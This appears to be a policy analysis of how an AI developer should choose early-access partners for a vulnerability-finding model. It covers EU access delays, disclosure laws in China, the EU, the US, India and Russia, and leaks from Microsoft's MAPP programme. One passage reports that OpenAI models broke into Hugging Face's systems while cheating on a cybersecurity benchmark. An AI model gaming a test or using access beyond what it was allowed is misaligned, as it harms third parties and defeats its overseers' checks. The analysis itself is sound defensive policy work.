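Spillover doesn't protect software that only one country uses. A national tax portal, a bank's in-house payment system or a water company's control software may have no users abroad, and outsiders rarely have the source code. Under the programmes' rules, a partner in California can't examine a Kenyan bank's software without an invitation, but an attacker will try anyway. Defenders will examine that code with the best tools only if the bank's maintainers get access or hire a security company that has it.

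A developer that ranks applicants by worldwide reach will put organizations whose software is used mainly in one country near the bottom. That software may still matter more to the people who live there than more widely used software does.

### The European Union's wait

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September after about five months of talks, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

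This seems to contradict the Financial Times, which reported in June that ENISA had joined Glasswing. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had promised access to Mythos 5 three months before ENISA got it, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports. ENISA may also have had the older Mythos Preview in the meantime. The US export controls of June account for some of the delay, but according to Resilient Cyber they lasted less than three weeks and ended on 30 June, which leaves more than two months unexplained.

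ENISA also started a version behind. It began using Mythos 5 three months after selected partners got it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026), and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

The delay probably left few flaws unpatched, because ENISA mainly advises and coordinates, and little of its own software is widely used. But European officials lost time they could have used to test the model and warn others about what it can do. The delay also shows how weak a government's position is when it has no legal claim to access. According to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* (Wondrasek, 2026), no EU law obliges a developer to give such a model to a government agency, so the Commission had to negotiate.

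If a bloc of 27 countries needs five months, a small country on its own will presumably need longer. Good relations with the United States may help, since Anthropic planned in May to expand Glasswing together with "US and allied governments". Japan and South Korea are US treaty allies, so their governments might be able to recommend local utilities. An Indian utility might have to make its case alone, because India has no such treaty. This is only an inference from one phrase, and Anthropic also said in June that it wanted to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

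### How long the head start lasts

Early access is most useful before attackers have an equally good model. In June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI was quicker. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported in late July that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. By September, GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Mythos Preview at writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, so Anthropic's lead on that test lasted five months at most.

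Mythos's lead in finding flaws may have been smaller. The security technologist Bruce Schneier flatly denied in June that Mythos was better at this than other models (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that it was better, though Mozilla was comparing it with an older model and may also have searched harder. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

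Defenders keep their head start until attackers can use such a model without anyone's approval, so a rival developer that also vets its users doesn't end it. The most obvious way for attackers to get that access is through an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. Anthropic warned that other companies could release Mythos-class models without safeguards against misuse, and we have now reached the early end of the period it forecast. A developer deciding on an applicant today should probably measure the remaining head start in months.

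Suppose attackers get a comparable model nine months after the first partners do, and a flaw takes four months to go from discovery to an installed fix. (Both numbers are made up, but four months is plausible because the usual disclosure window alone is 90 days.) A partner admitted on the first day has five months in which any flaw it finds will be fixed before attackers get their model. Each month of vetting shortens that period by a month, so a partner admitted after five months, the time ENISA waited, has almost no time left.

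A short lead also makes exclusion less valuable. An outsider who gets into a partner's account six months into a nine-month lead is three months ahead of other attackers, compared with 18 months if the lead were two years. Leaked details of an unpatched flaw lose value in a slightly different way, because other people keep finding the same flaws. By November, Anthropic's ledger contained 1,654 duplicates, according to VulnCheck.

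Early access can give the defenders who have it a lasting lead, because Anthropic has kept releasing newer versions of Mythos since April and can keep attackers one version behind by restricting each one at first. But an excluded hospital also stays one version behind, and attackers are much more likely than the hospital to find a way around the restriction.

### A small circle or a wide one

For shared software, there is a strong case for keeping the circle of partners small. Each partner is another place where something can leak. If each had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, 50 partners would have about a 40% chance of at least one, and 200 partners about 87%. The benefit of adding partners also falls, because the first ones maintain the software that nearly everyone uses, and the rest of the world receives their fixes for free. More partners would also send more reports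 to maintainers who are already overwhelmed.

Attackers can choose their targets, and they will tend to choose organizations that nobody has helped. A patched copy of Linux won't protect a bank from a flaw in its own payment system. The damage may also spread beyond the excluded country, since a foreign supplier with weak software can give attackers a way into its customers' networks at home.

The leak calculation also ignores differences in how dangerous partners are. A company that scans only its in-house software learns mostly about its own weaknesses, and if it leaks them, it is the main victim. The maintainers of an operating system learn about flaws that threaten everyone who runs it. So the partners who could help the world most could also harm it most through a leak, while a local utility could do less of either. That favours admitting many more local defenders than a ranking by reach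 would, as long as they use the model only on their own systems. This is difficult to guarantee. Anyone can download the source code of OpenSSL, so a local bank could use its account to search that code as easily as its own payment system, and its government might tell it to.

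## What can a partner's government make it hand over?

Some countries require companies to report vulnerabilities to the state, so a partner can keep every promise it makes to a developer and still have to pass on what it finds. The best-known law of this kind is China's regulation on the management of security vulnerabilities in network products. Three government bodies issued it in July 2021, and it took effect that September. The legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists it among China's current rules (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

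### Who has to report in China

*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, includes a machine translation of the full text. The duties differ for companies that make products, companies that run networks, and people who look for flaws.

Makers have the strictest duty. Under Article 7, a company that provides hardware or software and learns of a vulnerability in its product must send the details to a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology platform within two days. These include the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, possible harm and reach. The duty applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. Most patches take longer than two days, so the ministry will usually learn of a flaw while users are still exposed. Article 7 doesn't list a proof of concept among the details, but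 a good technical description would make it much easier for a skilled reader, or a strong model, to build one.

Article 8 requires network operators to verify and repair flaws in their own systems but doesn't mention telling the ministry. The law firm Garrigues points out that most companies in China are network operators, since the definition covers anyone who owns or manages a network.

Articles 9 and 10 cover researchers who find flaws in other firms' products. Article 10 only encourages them to report to the industry ministry or to one of several other state databases. Article 9 bars them from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, unless the authorities agree, and from giving unpublished details to anyone overseas except the maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Firefox can therefore tell Mozilla, but not CERT/CC or a foreign bank that uses Firefox.

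The researcher's report may reach the ministry anyway, because a maker subject to Article 7 must pass it on within two days. *Sleight of hand*, a second Atlantic Council report (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), concludes that China now collects nearly every vulnerability found there. That seems somewhat too strong, because if a maker does no business in China, a Chinese researcher can report a flaw to it without the ministry finding out. Cary and Del Rosso also write that companies must report flaws in products they use but don't make, which the wording of Article 7 does not require.

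The fines are small for a large company. In 2021, a maker that refused to correct a breach faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), according to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The manager responsible faced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

### What this means for flaws found by a model

The regulation doesn't distinguish between a flaw that an engineer finds and one that a model finds. What matters is whose product contains it.

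Suppose a Chinese phone maker gets early access and scans its own software. It must report every real flaw to the ministry within two days. If a flaw is in an open-source library inside the phone, Article 7 also requires the company to notify the library's maintainers. The two-day deadline presumably still applies, because the phone is vulnerable too. This is the worst case for everyone else, because the same library may run on millions of devices abroad.

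A Chinese bank that scans its in-house payment system is an operator, so under this regulation it must fix the vulnerabilities it finds but doesn't have to report them. A Chinese security firm that scans other companies' products counts as a researcher and doesn't have to report them either, though the state may have other ways to persuade it to report.

The ban on telling foreigners could also prevent a partner from meeting a developer's terms. If a developer asked its partners to pool their findings, the Chinese security firm would have to break Article 9 to comply. Even ordinary hosted access might break the ban, because the model runs on servers abroad and its findings exist there before the partner reads them. It is unclear from the text whether that counts as giving them to a foreign organization.

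### Where the reports go

Under Article 7, the industry ministry's platform forwards each report to CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response team, and to a notification centre that belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry.

CNCERT/CC runs a database called CNVD and shares its data with partner organizations, which should in theory use it to protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that one of these organizations is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another is Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem. A third is a Shanghai Jiao Tong University centre that researches both attack and defence.

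The documents show that this route exists. But Cary and Del Rosso couldn't see whether intelligence officers get the full technical details through it, or how quickly, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can use the industry ministry's platform.

Cary and Del Rosso did find signs that the makers don't always get the reports. CNVD published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing reports to the makers, they would have issued patches and CNVD could have published the flaws. The drop may also have come from Chinese researchers looking for fewer of these flaws. At least one foreign company that submitted its own flaws to the ministry said it got no reports back about flaws that others had found in its products. The platform probably has a defensive use too, as Cary and Del Rosso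 acknowledge. If Chinese security firms can read the reports, they can write rules to detect an attack before a patch exists.

### Companies that supply the intelligence service directly

The Ministry of State Security also has its own vulnerability database, CNNVD, which doesn't depend on the 2021 regulation. Private companies sign up to supply it as "technical support units". To join the top tier, a company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, including at least five critical ones. It must also give early warning of at least ten critical vulnerabilities that it sees attackers using. The lower tiers have smaller quotas.

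The number of units grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso added up the quotas and calculated that these companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including 141 critical ones. They had to assume that every company meets its quota, because the database doesn't record which company supplied each vulnerability.

For a developer, a company's status as a technical support unit is a much stronger warning than its nationality, because the company has agreed to deliver vulnerabilities to an intelligence service. A strong model would make that easier. A target of 35 flaws a year is modest compared with the 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox. A company's status is also easy to check because Cary and Del Rosso published the list of units, although it is now three years old. Of the 103 companies they identified on the industry ministry's lists, 48 also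 supplied the intelligence service's database.

### Do the reports reach attackers?

The evidence that companies' reports to the industry ministry lead to attacks is indirect, and Cary and Del Rosso don't document any case in which one did.

Some of the evidence is older than the regulation. In 2017 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future analysed publication delays at CNNVD. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary, the company found that the Ministry of State Security had probably passed severe vulnerabilities to its hackers and held back their publication. The ministry then wiped the historical data from the database's website. This is good evidence of what the intelligence service does with vulnerabilities once it has them, but it doesn't show that the service receives everything companies now have to report to a different ministry.

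Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* reported that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called the regulation a "likely" cause. The timing fits, but Microsoft had less than a year of data. The groups could also have found or bought more zero-days on their own.

The Alibaba case is better documented but slightly different. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, reported a severe flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. A month later the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

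Alibaba doesn't make Log4j, so on a plain reading the regulation only encouraged it to report, unless Log4j was also a component of Alibaba's own products. Scott and colleagues note that the ministry may instead have relied on a clause in the partnership contract. Either way, a Chinese company was penalized for telling only the maintainer, which is normal practice elsewhere. A developer therefore shouldn't rely much on the legal difference between "must report" and "is encouraged to". The case doesn't show what the ministry does with reports.

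Scott and colleagues tested whether the regulation had made Chinese researchers stop reporting flaws to foreign makers, using the public credits that Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and Red Hat give to people who report vulnerabilities. Apple's and VMware's credits did not change significantly around the time of the regulation, and F5 credited no Chinese organizations. Red Hat's credits to Chinese organizations dropped in 2017, too early for the regulation to be the cause.

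Only Microsoft's data showed an alarming drop, and US trade restrictions explain it better than China's reporting rule does. Microsoft's credits to Chinese organizations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, the month a draft of the rule first became public. Nearly all of the drop came from one company, Qihoo 360, which the US Commerce Department had put under trade restrictions on 5 June.

These results suggest that Chinese researchers mostly kept reporting flaws to foreign makers, at least at first. But the data stop less than a year after the regulation took effect, and the foreign company that Cary and Del Rosso mention saw a significant fall in reports from China. More importantly, the study can't show whether the Chinese state also gets the reports, since a researcher can report the same flaw to both Microsoft and the ministry.

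A developer should probably assume that Chinese intelligence can read the vulnerability reports a Chinese maker files. Its hackers probably use those reports, because an intelligence service that receives fresh zero-days by law would need a strong reason not to, but this has not been proven.

### The European Union's narrower duty

The EU now has a mandatory disclosure law too. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, the same day ENISA launched the reporting platform, according to Markovic (2026), *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Anyone who sells a product with digital elements in the EU has 24 hours to send an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

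These deadlines apply much more narrowly than China's, though they look as strict. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the duty covers only vulnerabilities that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting. (Makers must also report severe security incidents.) A partner has nothing to report if its model finds a flaw that nobody is attacking, or if it writes an exploit to test its own product.

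The report goes to a national response team, usually in the country where the maker has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The team then forwards it to its counterparts in every other member state where the product is available, so a report on a popular product could reach all 27 countries.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) notes that, in rare cases, a report could contain enough for even unskilled attackers to build an exploit. The first team may then delay forwarding it until users have a fix or some other protection. The team may also wait if the maker expects a fix within 72 hours, or withhold the report from a country whose team can't keep it secret.

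The regulation on delays doesn't prohibit recipients from using the reports to attack. In October 2023, cybersecurity experts had asked for the law to forbid agencies to use or share reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). For Denmark, ENISA's *List of CSIRTs Designated as Coordinators* (2026) gives a contact page on the website of the Danish Defence Intelligence Service. This doesn't show that Danish spies use the reports, but it suggests they could easily get them.

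The EU's duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. This limits the damage from a leak, though a leak could still reveal a flaw to more attackers.

### The United States, India and Russia

The United States has no comparable general duty to report flaws. Companies and researchers report them voluntarily, and Cary and Del Rosso found no way to compel them to submit vulnerabilities to the organizations that assign CVE numbers.

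US agencies do run offensive operations, however. When an agency finds a serious flaw itself, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide case by case whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for attacks. Scott and colleagues add that public documents don't make clear how the government handles flaws it learns about from companies. An American partner may therefore choose to give the government a zero-day with little idea of what the government will do with it.

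Since 2022 India has required organizations to report incidents to its emergency response team, CERT-In, within six hours of noticing them. A 2017 Russian law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to report incidents to a system run by the FSB, the security service. In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges accusing three FSB officers of hacking energy companies.

Scott and colleagues consider incident reporting less dangerous than China's requirement to report vulnerabilities, because the attacker has already got in and the victim may not know which flaw was used. That reasoning holds for the written rules in India and Russia. But the FSB, which receives the Russian reports, also carries out cyberattacks, and a Russian company would find it hard to refuse if the FSB asked for more than an incident report.

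### Four questions about a disclosure law

A developer can compare these laws by what triggers the duty to report, how early the report is due, who receives it, and whether a recipient also runs offensive operations. A list of friendly and hostile countries would hide most of these differences.

| | What triggers the duty | How early | Who receives the report | Does a recipient also attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
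| China | A maker learns of a flaw in its product | 2 days, usually before a fix | Industry ministry, police ministry, CNCERT/CC | Yes; the intelligence service also has access through CNCERT/CC's database |
| European Union | A malicious actor exploits a flaw, or a severe incident occurs | 24 hours for a first warning | National response teams and ENISA | Depends on the country |
| United States | No general duty to report a flaw | No deadline | Whoever the finder chooses | Yes, if the finder tells an agency that does |
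| India | An incident | 6 hours | CERT-In | CERT-In's own role is defensive |
| Russia | An incident at a critical infrastructure operator | Soon after the incident | FSB | Yes |

The trigger for reporting matters most when a partner has a strong model. A maker might find 200 flaws in its own product and take 90 days to fix them. Under China's rule, the state would learn of all 200 about 88 days before the fixes are ready. Under the EU's rule, it would learn only of those that attackers are already using. At the rate of exploitation VulnCheck found among the flaws Anthropic has published, that would be about one of the 200.

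The deadline matters less if the trigger is narrow. Europe's deadline of 24 hours is shorter than China's two days, but a model's findings are far safer under European law because its trigger is narrower. An accidental leak is more likely when more agencies receive the findings, and deliberate use is more likely when those agencies have an offensive role. A law with a broad trigger would be tolerable if the only recipient were a small defensive agency that could keep a secret and had no hackers to pass the findings to. China's law, as it applies to makers, does badly on all four questions.

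The answers also depend on what the applicant does. A Chinese phone maker has to report its findings, but a Chinese hospital that scans only its own records system doesn't. A developer that refused both because of the reporting rule would be wrong about the hospital, although it might have other reasons to refuse. Microsoft already makes a similar distinction in its partner programme by giving less detail to companies under mandatory disclosure laws.

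The test covers only written duties, but a government can also pressure a company by threatening its licence, withdrawing a contract or sending an official to visit. The Alibaba case suggests that a company can satisfy the text of the law and still suffer for it. The four questions can therefore identify a dangerous law, but a good result doesn't mean that a company in that country is free to refuse its government's demands.

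### Multinationals that do business in China

A developer can't avoid China's regulation just by admitting companies from other countries. The regulation covers providers of network products within China's territory, but it's unclear how it applies to a multinational with offices there. Cary and Del Rosso read it as covering any company that does business in China. A handful of foreign firms evidently agree, because they appear on a Chinese list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial products.

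Several American companies in Project Glasswing, including Apple and Microsoft, sell products in China. On Cary and Del Rosso's reading, those companies would have to tell the industry ministry about flaws that Mythos finds in those products. A German or Japanese manufacturer with a Chinese subsidiary would have the same obligation.

The two days start when the company in China "learns" of a flaw, and that date can be disputed. Suppose engineers in Munich use a model to find a flaw in a factory controller that the group's Shanghai subsidiary sells. If they tell nobody in Shanghai until the patch is ready, the group can argue that the two days don't start until then. Chinese officials could answer that the whole group is the provider, and that it knew from the first day. The group's argument fails if engineers in Shanghai maintain the controller's software, because they need the details to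 write the patch.

The subsidiary's managers would bear much of the risk in such a dispute, because they live in China and can be fined personally. That gives them good reason to report early if in doubt.

A developer should therefore ask a multinational applicant which of its companies sell products in China, whether staff there can see the model's findings, and whether the group already files reports with China's industry ministry. If the group does, the developer should expect it to report the model's findings too.

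## What went wrong in Microsoft's early-warning programme?

Through its Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft has told outside security companies, some of them Chinese, about unpatched vulnerabilities in its products since 2008. The program is a useful precedent for AI developers because it has run long enough for problems to emerge. Microsoft confirmed that a member leaked vulnerability information in 2012. It reportedly investigated members again after two much larger attacks, in 2021 and 2025, but has apparently published no findings about either.

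### What members received and promised

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, which the industry calls Patch Tuesday. When Microsoft (2008) announced MAPP that August, exploits for newly fixed flaws sometimes appeared within hours of a release. Security companies were taking apart the same fixes so they could block attacks on unpatched machines. Starting that October, MAPP gave these companies details of the flaws in advance.

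In November 2003, Microsoft began an earlier, much vaguer scheme that gave some large customers a rough idea of the next month's fixes. In April 2004 it extended the scheme to any customer who would sign a non-disclosure agreement. At least one customer broke the agreement, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Throws Doors Open on Early Security Bulletin Notifications* (2004). Microsoft then offered the notices to everyone, which did little harm because they were too vague to help an attacker.

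MAPP members received technical details, step-by-step instructions for triggering a flaw, and a proof of concept, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. An antivirus company can run the proof of concept against its own product to see whether the product stops the attack, but a hacker can use it as a starting point for an exploit.

Adegbite, Reavey and Moussouris presented the programme for Microsoft at the Black Hat security conference and listed its entry conditions. A member had to be a commercial vendor with many Microsoft customers, build protections from the information, sell no attack tools and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The presenters acknowledged in their slides that information could leak, but wrote that "the benefits outweigh the risk" and that safeguards were in place, without describing them. The contract also forbids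 members to take part in offensive attacks, according to a Microsoft spokesman cited much later in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025).

None of these conditions dealt with what a member's government could demand. An older version of Microsoft's FAQ has no condition about this either.

The programme became more exposed to leaks over the years because it added members and gave some of them earlier notice. It had 65 members in 2010, 81 in 2021 and around 100 in 2025. At first every member got one day's notice before a patch. In 2013 Microsoft promised three business days to selected partners who met "stringent criteria" (*Announcing the 2013 MSRC Progress Report featuring MAPP expansions*). By 2025, most members still got 24 hours, but a small group could learn of a flaw two weeks before the patch.

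There is little public evidence of how much protection MAPP provided. Microsoft (2010) quoted one member, the security company Sourcefire, as saying that the programme had cut the risk of attack by more than 75% in some cases. Sourcefire had an interest in the programme, and "some cases" could mean very few.

### 2012: a leak with fingerprints

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within two days, code that crashed unpatched machines was public. Microsoft admitted almost immediately that the code seemed to match information it had given MAPP members (Wee (2012), in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*).

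The code itself was the best evidence. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognized data in the code that he had written to test it. He had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which passes researchers' findings to software makers, and ZDI denied leaking it. The published version had been compiled in November 2011 and, as SC Media reported, contained the text "MSRC11678". MSRC is the Microsoft Security Response Center, so the code had apparently passed through Microsoft after it left ZDI, which supports ZDI's denial.

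A break-in at Microsoft could also have left these traces. A Threatpost article, reproduced by Vulners, argued that this was unlikely because an intruder would hardly reveal the break-in by posting identifiable code on a public site, and other stolen exploits would probably have surfaced too.

In May Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, as the culprit and removed it from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement (Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*). Microsoft wouldn't explain how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the company had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. DPTech's motive is also unknown, and the breach may have been the result of an employee's carelessness.

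The evidence that MAPP information leaked is strong, and anyone could check much of it. Outsiders have only Microsoft's statement that DPTech was responsible, though Microsoft had little reason to accuse a partner falsely. No public evidence ties the leak to the Chinese state.

The damage was fairly small because the code came out after the patch and only crashed machines. Investigators had something to trace only because somebody posted the code publicly. If a member had quietly passed the same file to an intelligence service, Auriemma would never have seen it, so one confirmed leak in 18 years is a poor guide to how often members leak.

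### 2021: the Exchange attacks

The next suspected leak involved Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. A Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in April 2021 cited people familiar with Microsoft's inquiry. They said Microsoft told MAPP's top tier about a critical Exchange flaw around 18 February and released the patch on 2 March. Between those dates, hackers broke into a huge number of servers, many of them over the last weekend in February. The attacks compromised more than 60,000 email systems in total, and Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls Hafnium.

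Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese members. Four members told Bloomberg that they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, in some cases without being asked. Microsoft declined to discuss possible leaks.

The main problem with the leak theory is that some hackers were exploiting the Exchange flaws before 18 February, so a MAPP leak can't have started those attacks. A leak could still explain why the attacks grew so quickly at the end of the month. Hackers who already had a working exploit didn't need technical details from a member. A hint that the patch was close would have given them a reason to use the exploit on as many servers as possible while it still worked. But they could also have guessed that the patch was close without a leak, or the attacks could have grown because other groups got hold of the exploit.

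This is weak evidence. It consists of two suggestive dates and anonymous accounts of whom Microsoft suspected, and no one has published anything like the marked code of 2012.

### 2025: the SharePoint attacks

The SharePoint case is better documented. The attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, affected only servers that organizations ran themselves. The notice dates below come from Dustin Childs, head of threat awareness at ZDI, as reported in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025). Most of the later dates come from Krebs on Security (2025).

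| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | A researcher breaks into SharePoint at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June | First notice to MAPP members |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice; earliest attacks that Microsoft observed |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which turns out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | The security firm Eye Security sees large-scale attacks |
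| 20 July | Microsoft begins releasing emergency fixes |

Microsoft identified three China-based groups among the attackers. It calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon state actors, while the third group, Storm-2603, spread ransomware. The attackers had hijacked more than 400 servers by late August, according to Paganini. The victims included the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

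Childs told Reuters that someone in MAPP had most likely used the information to build the exploits. He knows the programme well, since he worked in Microsoft's security response team and wrote its 2013 announcement about MAPP. But he isn't a neutral witness, because he works at ZDI, which had also held the exploit since May. A leak from MAPP would be less embarrassing for ZDI than a leak of its own.

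The three notice dates fall 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, matching the notice periods of MAPP's three tiers at the time. The top tier therefore probably heard on 24 June and the entry level only on 7 July. If an entry-level member was the source, it had to pass on the details and hackers had to attack with them in less than a day. If a member did leak, it was therefore more likely one of the trusted companies in the upper tiers. Microsoft hasn't said which tiers its Chinese members were in.

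Several other explanations are possible, and they don't all explain the same attacks.

Dinh Ho Anh Khoa won $100,000 at a contest in Berlin by combining a way around SharePoint's login with a flaw in how it unpacks data. He explained the method to Microsoft in a private room, according to Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks*. But anyone who followed the contest knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw and roughly what kind, and had 52 days to look for it before the first attacks on 7 July. An engineer at the security firm Tenable pointed out that another researcher, Soroush Dalili, had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini model (Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*). Reproducing the attack is easier with the patch to study, but nobody outside Microsoft should have had the patch when the attacks began.

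The contest also makes the timing less suspicious than it looks. If hackers working only from the contest were equally likely to start their attacks on any day between 16 May and 8 July, there was about a one in four chance that they would start after the first MAPP notice. The chance that they would start on the last day was only about 2%, though a group that expected a patch soon would have had a reason to hurry.

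Microsoft's fix of 8 July only partly closed the holes, and hackers found a way around it. They could have done so without help from a MAPP member, by studying the patch as they do every month. This accounts well for the large wave of attacks that Eye Security saw ten days later, but not for those that began before the patch came out. Childs argued that the exploit already in use on 7 July could get past the next day's patch, which would suggest that the attackers had unusually good information. However, it isn't clear that the earliest attacks used that version of the exploit.

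**Microsoft's own staff in China.** BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities* mentions an earlier report that Microsoft used employees in China to maintain SharePoint. An engineer who worked on the patch could have known about both the original flaw and the patch's weakness. A leak from such an engineer would fit the facts, but there is no public evidence that any of these employees leaked anything.

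If China's 2021 regulation applies to Microsoft, as Cary and Del Rosso's reading implies, the Chinese industry ministry could have learned of the flaw in May from a report by Microsoft itself. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft filed one.

Experts told The Wire China that it was highly unusual for several groups to attack at the same time, and that this was a sign of a leak. The timing suggests that the groups had a common source, but that source could have been a MAPP member, an engineer, a ministry, or one hacking team that found the flaw and shared it.

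A MAPP leak still seems the best single explanation for the attacks of 7 July, because Microsoft had given members full details shortly before. But the other explanations combined are probably about as likely, so the evidence for a leak is moderate. It is much stronger than in the Exchange case and much weaker than in the 2012 case.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating whether MAPP, its early-warning programme, had tipped off the hackers. As of December 2026, neither Microsoft nor any government appears to have published a conclusion about MAPP's role.

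Microsoft restricted Chinese members that July, citing disclosure laws and accusing no member. The restriction alone doesn't show that a leak had occurred, because a company can reasonably reduce a risk without knowing whether it has already come true. Some commentators still treated it as confirmation. Windows Central (2025) wrote that Microsoft had "evidently" found leaks or rogue members. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, argued that the decision appeared to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP information to hackers.

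### Who the Chinese members were

The Wire China reported that at least 19 of MAPP's roughly 100 members were Chinese when the SharePoint attacks began. It found 12 of the 19 on the public list of "technical support units", the companies that have agreed to supply vulnerabilities to a database run by China's civilian intelligence service. Ten of those 12 were in the list's top tier, including Tencent, NSFOCUS and Venustech.

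This doesn't prove that any of them passed on a MAPP notice. A large security company can meet its quota with its own research, and most of China's big ones seem to have signed up. But Microsoft was giving secret vulnerabilities to companies that had committed to regularly supplying vulnerabilities to an intelligence service, and it could have learned of that commitment from a public list.

Other connections are harder to interpret. NSFOCUS was founded by members of the Green Army, an early group of nationalist hackers, and Venustech has hired many such hackers. Security companies everywhere hire former hackers, so this alone is weak evidence of a risk. Legendsec is more worrying because its parent company, Qi An Xin, owned 13% of i-Soon, a hack-for-hire company, and was its second-largest shareholder. A check of Legendsec alone would have missed that stake.

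Because of US export restrictions, Microsoft removed two prominent Chinese members, Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020. A year before Qihoo 360's removal, Microsoft had named it one of MAPP's three top contributors, along with Tencent and Palo Alto Networks. Nobody has publicly suggested that Huawei or Qihoo 360 leaked MAPP information. Before July 2025, Microsoft is known to have removed Chinese members for a proven breach or because of US restrictions, but not for their ties to Chinese intelligence.

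### Why Microsoft kept them

The main argument for having Chinese members is that people in China use Windows too. Many rely on Chinese security products, and if the vendors get no warning, their customers are exposed from the moment a patch reveals the flaw to attackers. These customers can include the Chinese offices of foreign companies. The researcher Mei Danowski said that Venustech and NSFOCUS also have large businesses abroad, and thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose them as long as they weren't under sanctions.

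Microsoft also learns from the programme's members, which have to report on the attacks they see. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, suspected a leak and thought there had been too little oversight, but he told The Wire China that having Chinese partners was still good because it gives the United States more visibility into what China can do. In 2021 Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Bloomberg that Microsoft uses the programme to its own advantage.

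Microsoft also had a commercial motive. China brought in about 2% of its sales, or $2.9 billion a year by early 2020, and publicly expelling Chinese companies might have put that revenue at risk. This is a reason not to rely on Microsoft's judgement alone, although it doesn't refute the argument about protecting users.

Protecting users seems a stronger reason to include Chinese companies than learning from them, because a company that works with an intelligence service can choose what to report. How strong a reason it is depends on how many attacks the Chinese members stopped. Microsoft should have a rough idea, since members now have to report which flaws they covered within 30 days of each release, but it hasn't published the figures.

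### The tiers since 2025

After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft announced in August 2025 that it had limited access for companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments" (Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025)). It didn't expel its Chinese members, and the programme's membership list still included at least ten Chinese companies in June 2026, among them Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs.

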